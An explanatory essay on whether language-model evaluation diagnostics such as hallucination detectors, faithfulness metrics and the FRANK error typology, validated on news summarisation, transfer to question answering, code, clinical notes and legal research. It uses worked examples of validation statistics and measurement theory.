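# Whether evaluation diagnostics validated on one language task transfer to tasks with different outputs and ground truth

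## What does it mean for an evaluation diagnostic to transfer?

An evaluation diagnostic is a named type of error together with a procedure for finding it in a language model's output. "Hallucination" is the best-known such error, and a typical procedure checks each sentence of a summary against the original document. Researchers developed many of these diagnostics for text summarisation, and evaluators now apply them to question answering, computer code, medical notes and legal research. Researchers validate a diagnostic on a task by comparing its results with judgements they trust. The diagnostic transfers to a new task if its results still mean the same thing there.

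Transfer is hard because tasks differ in their ground truth, which is whatever determines whether an output is right. In an invented example, a hospital report gives a patient's dose of a drug as 5 mg a day, and a model writes 50 mg. If the model was summarising the report, a reader can find the error by comparing the two, without knowing any pharmacology. If the model was instead asked for the usual daily dose without being given a document (a closed-book question), one patient's report can't settle the answer, and the evaluator needs a reference answer, perhaps from the drug's official label. If the model writes a program that calculates doses from body weight, a programmer can find the error by running the program for a patient whose correct dose is 5 mg and getting 50. The cause may be a misplaced decimal point rather than a line that states a false dose. If the model drafts a clinical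 note from a recorded consultation, the evaluator can check the note against the recording, but doctors sometimes misspeak, so a clinician with the patient's chart may have to decide whether the dose is right.

The case also shows the difference between faithfulness and factuality, which people often confuse. An output is faithful if it agrees with the source the model received, and factual if it agrees with the world. If the report had misprinted the dose as 50 mg, a summary that gave 50 mg would be faithful but false. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction and describes hallucination as content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, the source gives 2019 as the year an Ebola vaccine was approved, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination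 adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true. Researchers disagree about how far these terms apply beyond summarisation. For comparing tasks, the broadest usable definition of hallucination is content that the relevant ground truth does not support.

### Vocabulary, structure and failure analysis

The vocabulary of a diagnostic is its set of error names and their definitions. It may be a single term or an error typology, which is a fixed list of error types that annotators or programs assign to outputs, such as the FRANK typology for summaries. A vocabulary transfers if people working on the new task can apply each name with its original meaning, agree with one another when they do, and find a name for every error that matters. For example, "wrong number" transfers easily from summaries to clinical notes, but "contradicts the source" doesn't apply to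 a closed-book answer, which has no source.

A missing diagnostic is harder to notice than one that doesn't fit the task. Reynolds (2026) gives a hypothetical legal example in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research application. These figures can both be true even if a fifth of the finished memos omit a controlling case (a precedent that decides the matter), because neither study counted omissions.

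The structure of a diagnostic consists of a unit of judgement (the piece of output that gets a verdict), the evidence for the verdict, a rule for reaching it, and a way of aggregating verdicts into a score. If a summary of the hospital report makes five claims and only the dose is wrong, then with the claim as the unit, the report as evidence and "supported or not" as the rule, the share of supported claims is 0.8. Changing only the aggregation, so that one unsupported claim fails the whole summary, lowers the score to 0. Either score may suit a summary, but an average over lines would mislead for a dosing program, because a program with four correct lines out of five still returns the wrong dose.

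In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick used the term "structural fidelity" for the required match between a scoring rule and its subject matter. His example was a total score on an algebra test, which lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another.

A structure transfers if the same procedure reaches correct verdicts about as often against the new ground truth. Sometimes the procedure cannot run at all on the new task. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes metrics that generate questions from a summary and its source, then compare the answers found in the two texts. These metrics cannot run on a closed-book answer, which has no source text. Malin and colleagues point out that evaluators can check a summary against its source alone but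 need an outside ground truth for an open question. Evaluators can use a retrieved encyclopedia article as the source, but the article may be wrong or may not cover the point. Using it also changes the task of the verifier (the program, model or person that checks each unit).

Failure analysis traces errors to their causes and consequences, so it transfers only if an error with the same name still indicates a similar cause and a similar harm. A wrong dose in a summary suggests that the model misread or miscopied the source. In a closed-book answer, it suggests that the model never learned the fact or recalled it badly, and in a dosing program it may come from a confusion of units. Ji and colleagues trace much hallucination to training pairs in which the reference text contains facts missing from the source, which teaches the model to add material. That explanation depends on there being a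 source and a reference, so a developer who applied it to the dosing program would probably look for the fault in the wrong place. The consequences of an error also differ between tasks. Ji and colleagues found very low tolerance for hallucination in summarisation and more in open-ended conversation, where designers also want to keep the user engaged.

These parts can travel separately. "Wrong number" may remain a perfectly good name on a task where every existing detector of wrong numbers fails.

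### How the tasks differ

The table sets out six tasks on which evaluators use these diagnostics. Abstention means a model's declining to answer.

| Task | Form of output | Ground truth | Acceptable outputs | Can abstention be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Short free text | The source document | Many | Rarely; a readable source always has something to summarise |
| Document-grounded question answering | A phrase or short passage | The supplied document, often with a reference answer | Few for short answers, many for long ones | Yes, if the document lacks the answer |
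| Closed-book question answering | A phrase or short passage | A reference answer, or the state of the world at a given date | Often one fact, with several wordings | Yes, if the model does not know |
| Code generation | A program | A test suite or specification | Unlimited, provided they behave correctly | Rarely; for instance, if the requirements contradict each other |
| Clinical notes | A document with set sections | The consultation, the patient's record and a clinician's judgement | Many wordings of a fixed set of facts | Yes, for an item that nobody discussed |
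| Legal research | An answer or memo with citations | The law in force in the jurisdiction, as an expert reads it | Several where the law is unsettled; some authorities are obligatory | Yes, if essential facts are missing |

The number of acceptable outputs limits which checks make sense. Exact match, which passes an output only if identical to the reference, works for yes-or-no and one-word answers. It would fail almost every good summary because, as Malin and colleagues observe, there is no single correct one. It is even less suited to code, since two programs can behave identically but share almost no lines.

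A detector that only counts unsupported claims gives a perfect score to a model that always abstains, because "I don't know" contains no unsupported claim. This flaw would hardly be noticeable on summaries.

### Validation against human labels

To validate a detector, researchers usually have people label a sample of outputs and then compare the detector's results with those labels. Suppose experts read 100 sentences from summaries and find errors in 20. The base rate, the share of outputs that contain the error, is 20%. If the detector matches the experts' labels on 88 sentences, that is only eight more than the 80 it would match by never flagging anything.

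When people give ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers commonly report the correlation between those ratings and the metric's scores. If raters score three summaries 1, 3 and 5 for faithfulness and a metric scores the same summaries 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the correlation is 1.0. That correlation doesn't determine which metric score should count as a failure.

The labels themselves need checking, which is the purpose of annotator agreement. Let two annotators label the 100 sentences. They both mark 15 as errors and both pass 75, and each marks 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90%, but some of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

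κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each annotator marks 20% as errors, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that chance spreads verdicts evenly over the categories, so chance agreement here is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80 for the same labels. Kappas are therefore comparable only within one version. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had experts code 445 language-model benchmarks. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of .524 over 30 questions, which is moderate agreement. High agreement would not have guaranteed correct labels, because two annotators who see only the source document can agree perfectly that a true addition is an error.

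Three measures describe the detector's own mistakes:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real errors that the detector flags. If it flags 16 of the 20, sensitivity is 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct outputs that it leaves alone. If it passes 72 of the 80 correct sentences, specificity is 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right. The detector raised 16 true alarms and 8 false ones, so precision is 16 / 24, or 67%.

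A detector's precision depends on the base rate of errors, so it can change between tasks even when sensitivity and specificity don't. If the detector is moved to a task where 2% of outputs contain the error, and its sensitivity stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%, then among 1,000 outputs it flags 16 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct outputs. Its precision falls from about 67% to 14%, or about six false alarms for every error it catches.

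Sensitivity can also change between tasks. Suppose the original 20 errors were 16 wrong numbers and 4 wrong attributions, and the detector caught every wrong number and no wrong attribution. On a task where the two types are equally common, the same detector's sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%. Reynolds describes the same problem in legal review. Lawyers may catch 90% of defects on average, but a smaller share of those in the highest-scoring systems if those systems fail mainly by omission. If researchers publish only an overall figure, later users can't correct for a different mix of errors.

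AUROC applies to detectors that output a suspicion score. It is the probability that a random erroneous output gets a higher score than a random correct one, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two erroneous sentences score 0.9 and 0.5, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The erroneous sentence has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC needs no threshold and does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing tasks. For the same reason, a hospital can't work out from AUROC alone how many false alarms to expect.

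Which metric matters depends on the use. In the review by Bean and colleagues, a language model screened 2,189 articles for relevance. On a test set of 50 articles with human labels, it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) of 84%. Human reviewers then checked all 522 articles that passed the screening, so they could remove wrong inclusions, but nobody would see wrong exclusions. Sensitivity therefore mattered most, and it cannot be read from F1 alone. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have lost relevant articles undetected.

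### Validity belongs to a use

Measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with turning concepts into numbers, has a general account of this dependence. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the observable quantity that stands in for it. Use matters even for something as easy to observe as height. Standing height is a sensible basis for placing a kitchen counter, but not if the cook uses a wheelchair, however accurate the measurement.

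Their medical example had more serious results. Developers of US healthcare software used the cost of patients' past care to predict who most needed extra help. Cost measured past spending, but it failed as a measure of need because Black patients had less access to care and so had incurred lower costs than other patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

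Jacobs and Wallach also separate reliability, whether similar inputs yield similar measurements, from construct validity, whether the measurements are meaningful and useful. They treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, several of which apply directly to a hallucination score. Content validity requires the score to cover every relevant part of the concept. Convergent validity requires it to correlate with established measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity requires it not to track something else, such as sentence length. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives false security, which is a danger when researchers test one automatic detector against another.

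Messick argues that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what its scores mean. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) likewise treats the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test" as incorrect. Whether the meaning of the scores holds is an empirical question in each new setting. Messick names two main threats to validity. A test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, like a legal check that ignores omitted cases, or its scores may reflect something irrelevant, like a detector that reacts to unfamiliar medical abbreviations.

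Not everyone accepts this view. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, contrasts it with an instrument-based view, on which validity is a property of the test. The dispute changes little for transfer, because someone who holds the instrument-based view must still find out whether a detector built on news summaries responds to the same thing in clinical notes. Running identical code on both doesn't show that it does. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which concerns attempts to make models misbehave, applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

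People who build language-model tests often don't explain why their tests are valid. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon, through a task and a metric, to a claim. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is school word problems and the metric is exact match. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These figures describe benchmarks, not error detectors, but a hallucination score depends on the same chain. Bean and colleagues also count failure analysis as evidence of validity. For example, if the failures on a reasoning test turn out to be formatting mistakes, the test is measuring something besides reasoning.

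The more a new task differs from the one a diagnostic was validated on, the more new evidence the transfer needs. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that the burden of evidence grows with the gap between what an evaluator measured and what the evaluator claims. For example, success on olympiad mathematics is fair evidence about textbook algebra but weak evidence about human-level reasoning. Reynolds suggests locating the gap by comparing two studies on five points: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. Studies that share a label such as "legal tasks" may still differ on all five. Moving a detector from news summaries to clinical notes changes the population, and it also changes the outcome from "the article does not support this" to "a clinician judges this wrong".

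A hospital can avoid the problem by labelling a sample of its own notes and testing the detector on those. Reynolds calls this replacement, because the result on summaries contributes nothing to the local result. The local test alone is not evidence of transfer, but an evaluator could look for such evidence by running several detectors on both tasks and checking whether their accuracy on summaries predicts their accuracy on notes.

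## Which diagnostics were built for summarisation, and how well were they validated?

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured how often news summaries contain intrinsic and extrinsic errors. They randomly chose 500 BBC articles from XSum, which pairs each article with a one-sentence summary. Each article had five summaries, one by the journalist and four by neural networks of that period. Three trained annotators read all 2,500 summaries, marked any words that the article did not support and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic.

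One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. Calling Khan a "former London mayor" was an intrinsic error, because the model wrongly combined a name and an office that were both in the article. Calling the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith" was an extrinsic error, because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

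Between 73% and 79% of each model's summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported. Extrinsic errors affected 63–72% of the summaries and intrinsic errors 17–20%. The journalists' summaries contained unsupported words at a similar rate, 77%, and these were nearly always extrinsic. This is because XSum uses the sentence that introduced each article as its summary, and journalists often put facts there that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

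In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to decide whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. The best model, which was built on the pretrained language model BERT, produced summaries that were unsupported but true in 7.8% of 500 cases, the highest share of any model. Since 73.1% of its summaries had unsupported content, about 11% of its unsupported summaries were true, compared with about 3% for the worst model. These percentages probably understate how many individual additions were true, because the annotators judged whole summaries, and one false detail made a summary false. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' summaries were true and left them out of this round. If those summaries were true, a detector that checks only the article would wrongly flag most of them. Maynez and colleagues argued that true additions are acceptable if they improve a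 summary, but noted that researchers had no consensus on this.

Agreement was good. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.67–0.73 for labelling words and 0.88–0.91 for judging truth.

### The FRANK typology

A developer who knows that an error is intrinsic still doesn't know whether the model got a name, a verb or a date wrong. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, therefore proposed seven narrower types. The table applies them to an invented news item:

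> The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in it. Engineer Ana Ruiz said repairs would begin in May.

| Type | What is wrong | Faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (or predicate) error | What happened | The council reopened Mill Bridge on Monday. |
| Entity error | Who or what took part | Ana Ruiz closed Mill Bridge on Monday. |
| Circumstance error | The time, place or manner | The council closed Mill Bridge in May. |
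| Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing or to nothing | The council closed Mill Bridge. She expects repairs to begin in May. |
| Discourse link error | The order or causal link between statements | Engineers found cracks in Mill Bridge after the council closed it. |
| Out-of-article error | The article does not contain the information | The repairs will cost £2 million. |
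| Grammatical error | The sentence is too garbled to check | Bridge the closed have cracks Monday council. |

An out-of-article error is the same thing as an extrinsic error. Most of the other types are intrinsic.

Pagnoni and colleagues collected 2,250 summaries that nine models wrote of articles from XSum and from CNN/DailyMail, a news collection with summaries of about three sentences. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence was factual, meaning faithful to the article, and chose one or more error types if it was not. Workers had to score at least 85% on a test, and the researchers kept checking them by inserting sentences with artificial errors.

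The workers agreed moderately on whether a sentence was wrong, with a kappa of 0.58 over 4,942 sentences. Their majority verdict matched an expert's much better (0.86), though on only 20 summaries. They agreed less on the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 even among sentences that all three considered wrong. They often confused relation and circumstance errors with out-of-article errors, which makes it harder to separate intrinsic errors from extrinsic ones. They also overlooked many coreference errors. When two workers reported one and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 70% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues blamed the annotators rather than the scheme, since someone who has just read the article easily fills in whom "she" refers to.

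The vocabulary's seven types covered all but about 1% of errors. Its main weakness was that people could not apply the names consistently. Automatic detectors have been tested even less on this point. According to *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), most validation studies test only whether a detector gives the right yes-or-no verdict on a whole output, and only one earlier study had tested whether detectors locate the specific error.

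### How the automatic metrics work

The oldest metrics count the words that a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. Suppose the reference is "The council closed Mill Bridge on Monday" and a model writes "The council reopened Mill Bridge on Monday". Six of the seven words match, so precision (the share of the model's words that match) and recall (the share of the reference's words that match) are both 6/7. The ROUGE-1 score is their harmonic mean, 0.86. Four of the six word pairs match, so ROUGE-2 is 0.67. A faithful alternative, "Cracks forced officials to shut the crossing", shares only the word "the" with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.14.

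The same thing happens with real summaries. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" became mayor of London still had a ROUGE-1 score of 45.7 out of 100. Across all their summaries, the Spearman correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgements of faithfulness was 0.20. (Spearman's correlation is 1 if two measures rank the summaries identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.)

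Entailment metrics compare the summary with the article rather than with a reference summary. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A classifier takes the article and a summary sentence, then estimates the probabilities that the article entails the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For the bridge story, a good classifier would find that the article contradicts "reopened" and neither supports nor contradicts the £2 million. The metric then combines the results for each sentence, often by averaging.

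The variants differ mainly in the size of the pieces they compare. FactCC checks whole summary sentences, while DAE checks grammatical relations between words. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that SummaC splits both the article and the summary into sentences and scores each pair. This helps with a mismatch that Maynez and colleagues acknowledged in their own classifier, which they trained on pairs of single sentences but applied to entire articles. Even so, the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness, more than twice that of ROUGE-1, but only 0.26 with factuality. They also pointed out that a system can easily game such a metric by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

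Question-answering metrics work in three steps. A program generates questions from the summary, a second program answers each question from the summary and again from the article, and the metric compares the answers. From "The council closed Mill Bridge in May", the first program might generate "When did the council close Mill Bridge?" The summary gives "May" and the article gives "Monday", so the metric detects the error. *LongSumEval* (2026) turns the comparisons into a score:

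consistency = (1/n) × (sum of sᵢ over the questions where sᵢ > τ)

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the similarity between the two answers to question i, and τ is a threshold below which an answer scores zero. With similarities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, the score is 2.5 / 4, or 0.63. The method also works in reverse, by generating questions from the article and counting how many can be answered from the summary. This version measures coverage, so it can detect omissions, which a check that starts from the summary cannot.

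The questions may not cover the error, however. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". Their program generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from both texts was "coal". The metric's correlation with faithfulness was 0.04, close to zero. They suspected that errors accumulated over the metric's steps, partly because a question generated from a false summary may contain the false statement.

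The newest of these metrics split a summary into short claims and report the share that the source supports, which was 0.8 for the hospital summary in the earlier example. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) scores conversation summaries this way. A language model usually splits the summary and checks the claims. For the summaries in the multi-task benchmark *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 did both, and the researchers agreed with its verdicts on 91 of 100 claims.

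Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always make detectors more accurate. Tamber and colleagues ran several detectors on four datasets of summaries, both claim by claim and on whole summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. A small version of the detector MiniCheck averaged 68.8% on claims and 62.5% on whole summaries, but a larger version did better on whole summaries (73.5%) than on claims (71.2%).

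The evidence a metric checks claims against may matter more than splitting the summary into claims. Earlier studies had found that language models' summaries were more factually consistent than human-written ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applied four claim-splitting metrics that consult outside knowledge, and human summaries scored higher by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. Its explanation is that people more often add context deliberately, while models more often make things up, so checking against the source alone penalises people more. This fits what Maynez and colleagues saw in the journalists' sentences in 2020.

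### Validation on other kinds of summary

These metrics had trouble transferring even from one set of news articles to another. Pagnoni and colleagues compared several metrics with their human labels, controlling for the model and collection each summary came from. Without that control, a metric could get a high correlation merely by giving low scores to everything from a bad model. FactCC's correlation with the human labels was 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail but 0.07 on XSum, probably because out-of-article errors, which the metric may not capture well, are far more common in XSum. No metric had an overall correlation above 0.30.

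Newer summarisation models caused a similar drop. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets of human labels and grouped the summaries by the generation of model that wrote them. On CNN/DailyMail, the metrics' balanced accuracy was about 10 points lower on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest, whose mistakes were often obvious, such as repetition. QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. Old models had written most of the labelled summaries, so the usual overall scores hid this decline. On XSum the pattern was less clear.

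Tang and colleagues also found that the best threshold for calling a summary faithful was higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum for every metric they examined, so no single threshold suited both. The human labels also conflicted for 98 summaries that appear in both FRANK and the data of Maynez and colleagues. These summaries were labelled consistent with their articles in one dataset but not in the other, and Tang and colleagues had to settle the cases themselves.

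Some metrics may respond to superficial features. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested this by training a simple classifier to predict human labels using only such features, including word overlap. All the metrics performed best on the summaries that were easy for this classifier. Even the stronger metrics did poorly on the hard summaries, where these features were misleading. A metric that relies on word overlap can look accurate on news but fail on a task where correct outputs share few words with the source.

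Most validation has used news. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) lists 15 datasets for testing summarisation metrics, of which seven contain only news and only three cover a broad range of domains. It cites a study by Ramprasad and colleagues in which entailment and question-answering metrics had correlations of 0.45–0.59 with human judgements on news, but between −0.03 and 0.11 on biomedical texts. The task was still summarisation and the ground truth was still the source document, so a change of subject matter was enough to remove most of the correlation.

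Dai and colleagues suggest that question-answering metrics may work less well in specialised fields because they usually build their questions around named entities such as people, and a field may have other important entities that no existing tool recognises. They also object that one widely used definition of consistency covers all the facts in a summary while another leaves out personal and social statements, so two datasets can label the same summary differently. They add that linguistic categories such as "discourse link error" help developers but may not match what readers of summaries care about.

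A change of domain doesn't always have this effect. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), which compares 14 metrics on seven datasets, a version of SummaC agreed with human judgements of consistency slightly better on scientific papers than on news (Kendall correlations, another measure of rank agreement, of 0.70 and 0.65). The study still concludes that specialised consistency metrics, as a group, do well on news but don't generalise to specialised domains.

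### Harder errors

Real summaries often contain several errors, which makes it difficult to tell which one a metric has detected. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) avoided this by having people insert a single error into a human-written CNN/DailyMail summary with as small an edit as possible, producing 889 pairs of nearly identical summaries. For most pairs, the researchers told the editor which type of error to insert, from a list adapted from FRANK.

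Ma and colleagues measured consistency, which is how often a metric scores the edited summary lower than the original. On the pairs with prescribed error types, all 12 metrics were less consistent on intrinsic errors than on extrinsic ones. The gap was greatest for word-overlap metrics. ROUGE-2, used here to compare summaries with the article, was consistent on 78% of extrinsic pairs but only 57% of intrinsic pairs. This is probably because an extrinsic error usually adds a word that isn't in the article, while an intrinsic error rearranges words that are. The gap was small for the better metrics, and a few metrics did slightly better on intrinsic errors when measured by AUROC.

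The two measures also ranked the metrics differently. BARTScore, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text, was the most consistent at 92%, but its AUROC was only 0.60. For example, a hypothetical metric might give one article's correct and faulty summaries scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and another's 0.5 and 0.4. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its consistency is 100%. But the first faulty summary scores higher than the second correct one, so its AUROC is 0.75 and any threshold misclassifies at least one summary. Such a metric can help choose between two summaries of the same article, but it is poor at detecting whether a single summary is faulty.

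The metrics' AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.70 on BUMP, where human editors wrote the errors, and between 0.70 and 0.84 on a similar set of errors made by models. Summarisation models would rarely write the sentences that the editors wrote, so the BUMP figures do not predict how the metrics perform on ordinary model output. The difference does show that a metric's accuracy on one source of errors is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

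*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on summaries by ten language models current in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, sorted the unsupported content in its 660 summaries into three kinds. "Unwanted" content contradicts the passage or adds something untrue, "benign" content adds something that common knowledge or logic supports, and "questionable" content is open to dispute. The annotators' agreement was sometimes no better than chance until they discussed their labels. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most of the others were between 50% and 56%.

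Those results understate how well detectors would perform in ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose passages on which popular detectors disagreed. When Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable cases, the best detector given no examples reached 68.8%. The same model reached 84.0% when they showed it human-labelled summaries of the same article by other systems. This method requires people to label several summaries of every test article, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a stream of new documents.

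### How the error types aged

Ravichander and colleagues applied existing error categories to stronger models. They took 100 statements that their verifier had flagged in summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, all written by models that had done well on the task. Of the errors, 83% were intrinsic and 17% extrinsic. They then sorted the intrinsic errors by FRANK type and found that wrong entities and wrong relations were common, while grammatical errors were rare.

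Extrinsic errors, which add information from outside the article, predominated when Maynez and colleagues studied XSum summaries in 2020. Much of the apparent decline since then may come from the choice of articles, because Pagnoni and colleagues had already found out-of-article errors in only 4–17% of each model's faulty summaries on CNN/DailyMail. The rate also depends on the model. OLMo 7B, a small open model, produced 11 of the 17 extrinsic errors, and in a further sample of its errors, 46% were extrinsic.

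The decline in grammatical errors is more convincing because the articles came from the same collection. In 2021, these errors appeared in 10–24% of each model's faulty CNN/DailyMail summaries. A typology can therefore go out of date even on the task it was built for, as the models it describes improve.

Other researchers shortened the list. *FRSUM* (2022) merged coreference, discourse link and grammatical errors into "other" because they were rare. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) lists out-of-article, entity and relation errors, plus a "sentence error" for sentences that completely contradict the source. Dropping grammatical errors probably loses little, but dropping coreference errors is riskier. They appeared in a third of the faulty summaries by BART, one of the best models in the FRANK study. Annotators also overlooked them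 more often than any other type, so a low count may partly reflect missed errors.

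## Do hallucination and faithfulness keep their meaning when the ground truth changes?

A claim can be faithful but false, or true but unsupported, so support and truth can combine in four ways. Suppose a tourist leaflet reads "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened in 1899", where the year is a misprint for 1889. The table lists four claims a model might make and shows whether each is a hallucination on each of three tasks. In the closed-book case, the model never sees the leaflet, and the evaluator uses a correct reference answer.

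| Claim | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? | Hallucination in a summary of the leaflet? | Hallucination in an answer based on the leaflet? | Hallucination in a closed-book answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tower stands in Paris. | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| It opened in 1899. | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | No | Yes | Disputed, since some researchers accept true additions | Yes, if the user asked only what the leaflet says | No |
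| It stands in Lyon. | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts on Paris and Lyon are the same for every task, but those on the opening year and the builder vary. An evaluator who checked closed-book answers against this leaflet would pass the false year and flag the true builder.

How to judge an answer based on a document also depends on what the user wants. In *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", they count the answer as a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is true. Someone who just wanted to know where the Games were held would prefer "Paris". Bang and colleagues therefore advise deciding, for each application, whether following the instruction or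 being factual matters more.

### Van Deemter's logical account

The word "unsupported" covers several errors. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) separates them for data-to-text generation, in which a program turns structured data into prose. This case is easy to define because the text should express everything in the data and nothing else.

Van Deemter asks whether the input entails the output and whether the output entails the input. A ⊨ B means that A entails B. In the table, the restaurant data describe an Italian restaurant with low prices, and the weather data give a temperature above 22 °C.

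| Relation | Logical form | Restaurant output | Weather output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | input ⊨ output and output ⊨ input | An affordable Italian restaurant | Above 22 °C |
| Too weak | input ⊨ output only | An Italian restaurant | Above 21 °C |
| Too strong | output ⊨ input only | An affordable veggie Italian restaurant | Above 23 °C |
| Independent | Neither follows, but both can be true | A veggie restaurant | Below 25 °C |
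| Contradictory | input ⊨ not-output | An affordable Norwegian restaurant | Below 22 °C |

Earlier classifications merge some of these rows. Dušek and Kasner (2020) called an output a hallucination if it did not follow from the input, and an omission if the input did not follow from it. Both labels apply to "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", although only the second contradicts the data.

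The intrinsic and extrinsic categories of Ji and colleagues do separate that pair. However, "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" and "a veggie restaurant" both count as extrinsic, although the second also omits the cuisine and the price. The categories do not cover omission, so "an Italian restaurant" fits neither.

Thomson and Reiter's (2020) typology sorts errors by the kind of word that is wrong. Van Deemter thinks it would label all four faulty weather outputs "incorrect number", even "above 21 °C", which is true whenever the data are true. Van Deemter objects that all three schemes merge errors that would carry different risks in real use.

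The account also covers tautologies such as "Italian or not", which is true regardless of the data, and contradictions such as "a veggie steak restaurant".

Van Deemter admits several limits of the scheme. A program that applies it has to determine what follows from what, and ordinary language is often too vague for that. For example, it isn't clear whether "it's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 °C. A program that interprets words literally might also flag "wall-to-wall sunshine" because the weather data mention no walls. The scheme does not measure how much information an output adds or omits, or whether it is on topic, so "the cat is on the mat" falls into the same class as "a veggie restaurant". It also does not show how serious an error is.

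In a pilot study on advertisements, some texts contained claims that did not follow from the data, such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere". Van Deemter's team encouraged annotators to overlook these claims because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court. As van Deemter acknowledges, this changes the question from whether the data support a claim to whether the claim is likely to be true. The two questions can therefore be confused even when the source is complete and explicit.

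The account applies fully only when the output should express all of its input. A summary should still follow from its source but can omit some of it, so someone has to decide which omissions matter. For an open question, it is hard to say what input the answer expresses. Van Deemter suggests that evaluators would then have to ask whether the answer is true and whether it is informative enough for its purpose. Neither question has an objective answer for a political essay, for example.

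Van Deemter notes that applying the original scheme with the model's training data as the input would require a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The training data contain contradictions, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every output would count as supported.

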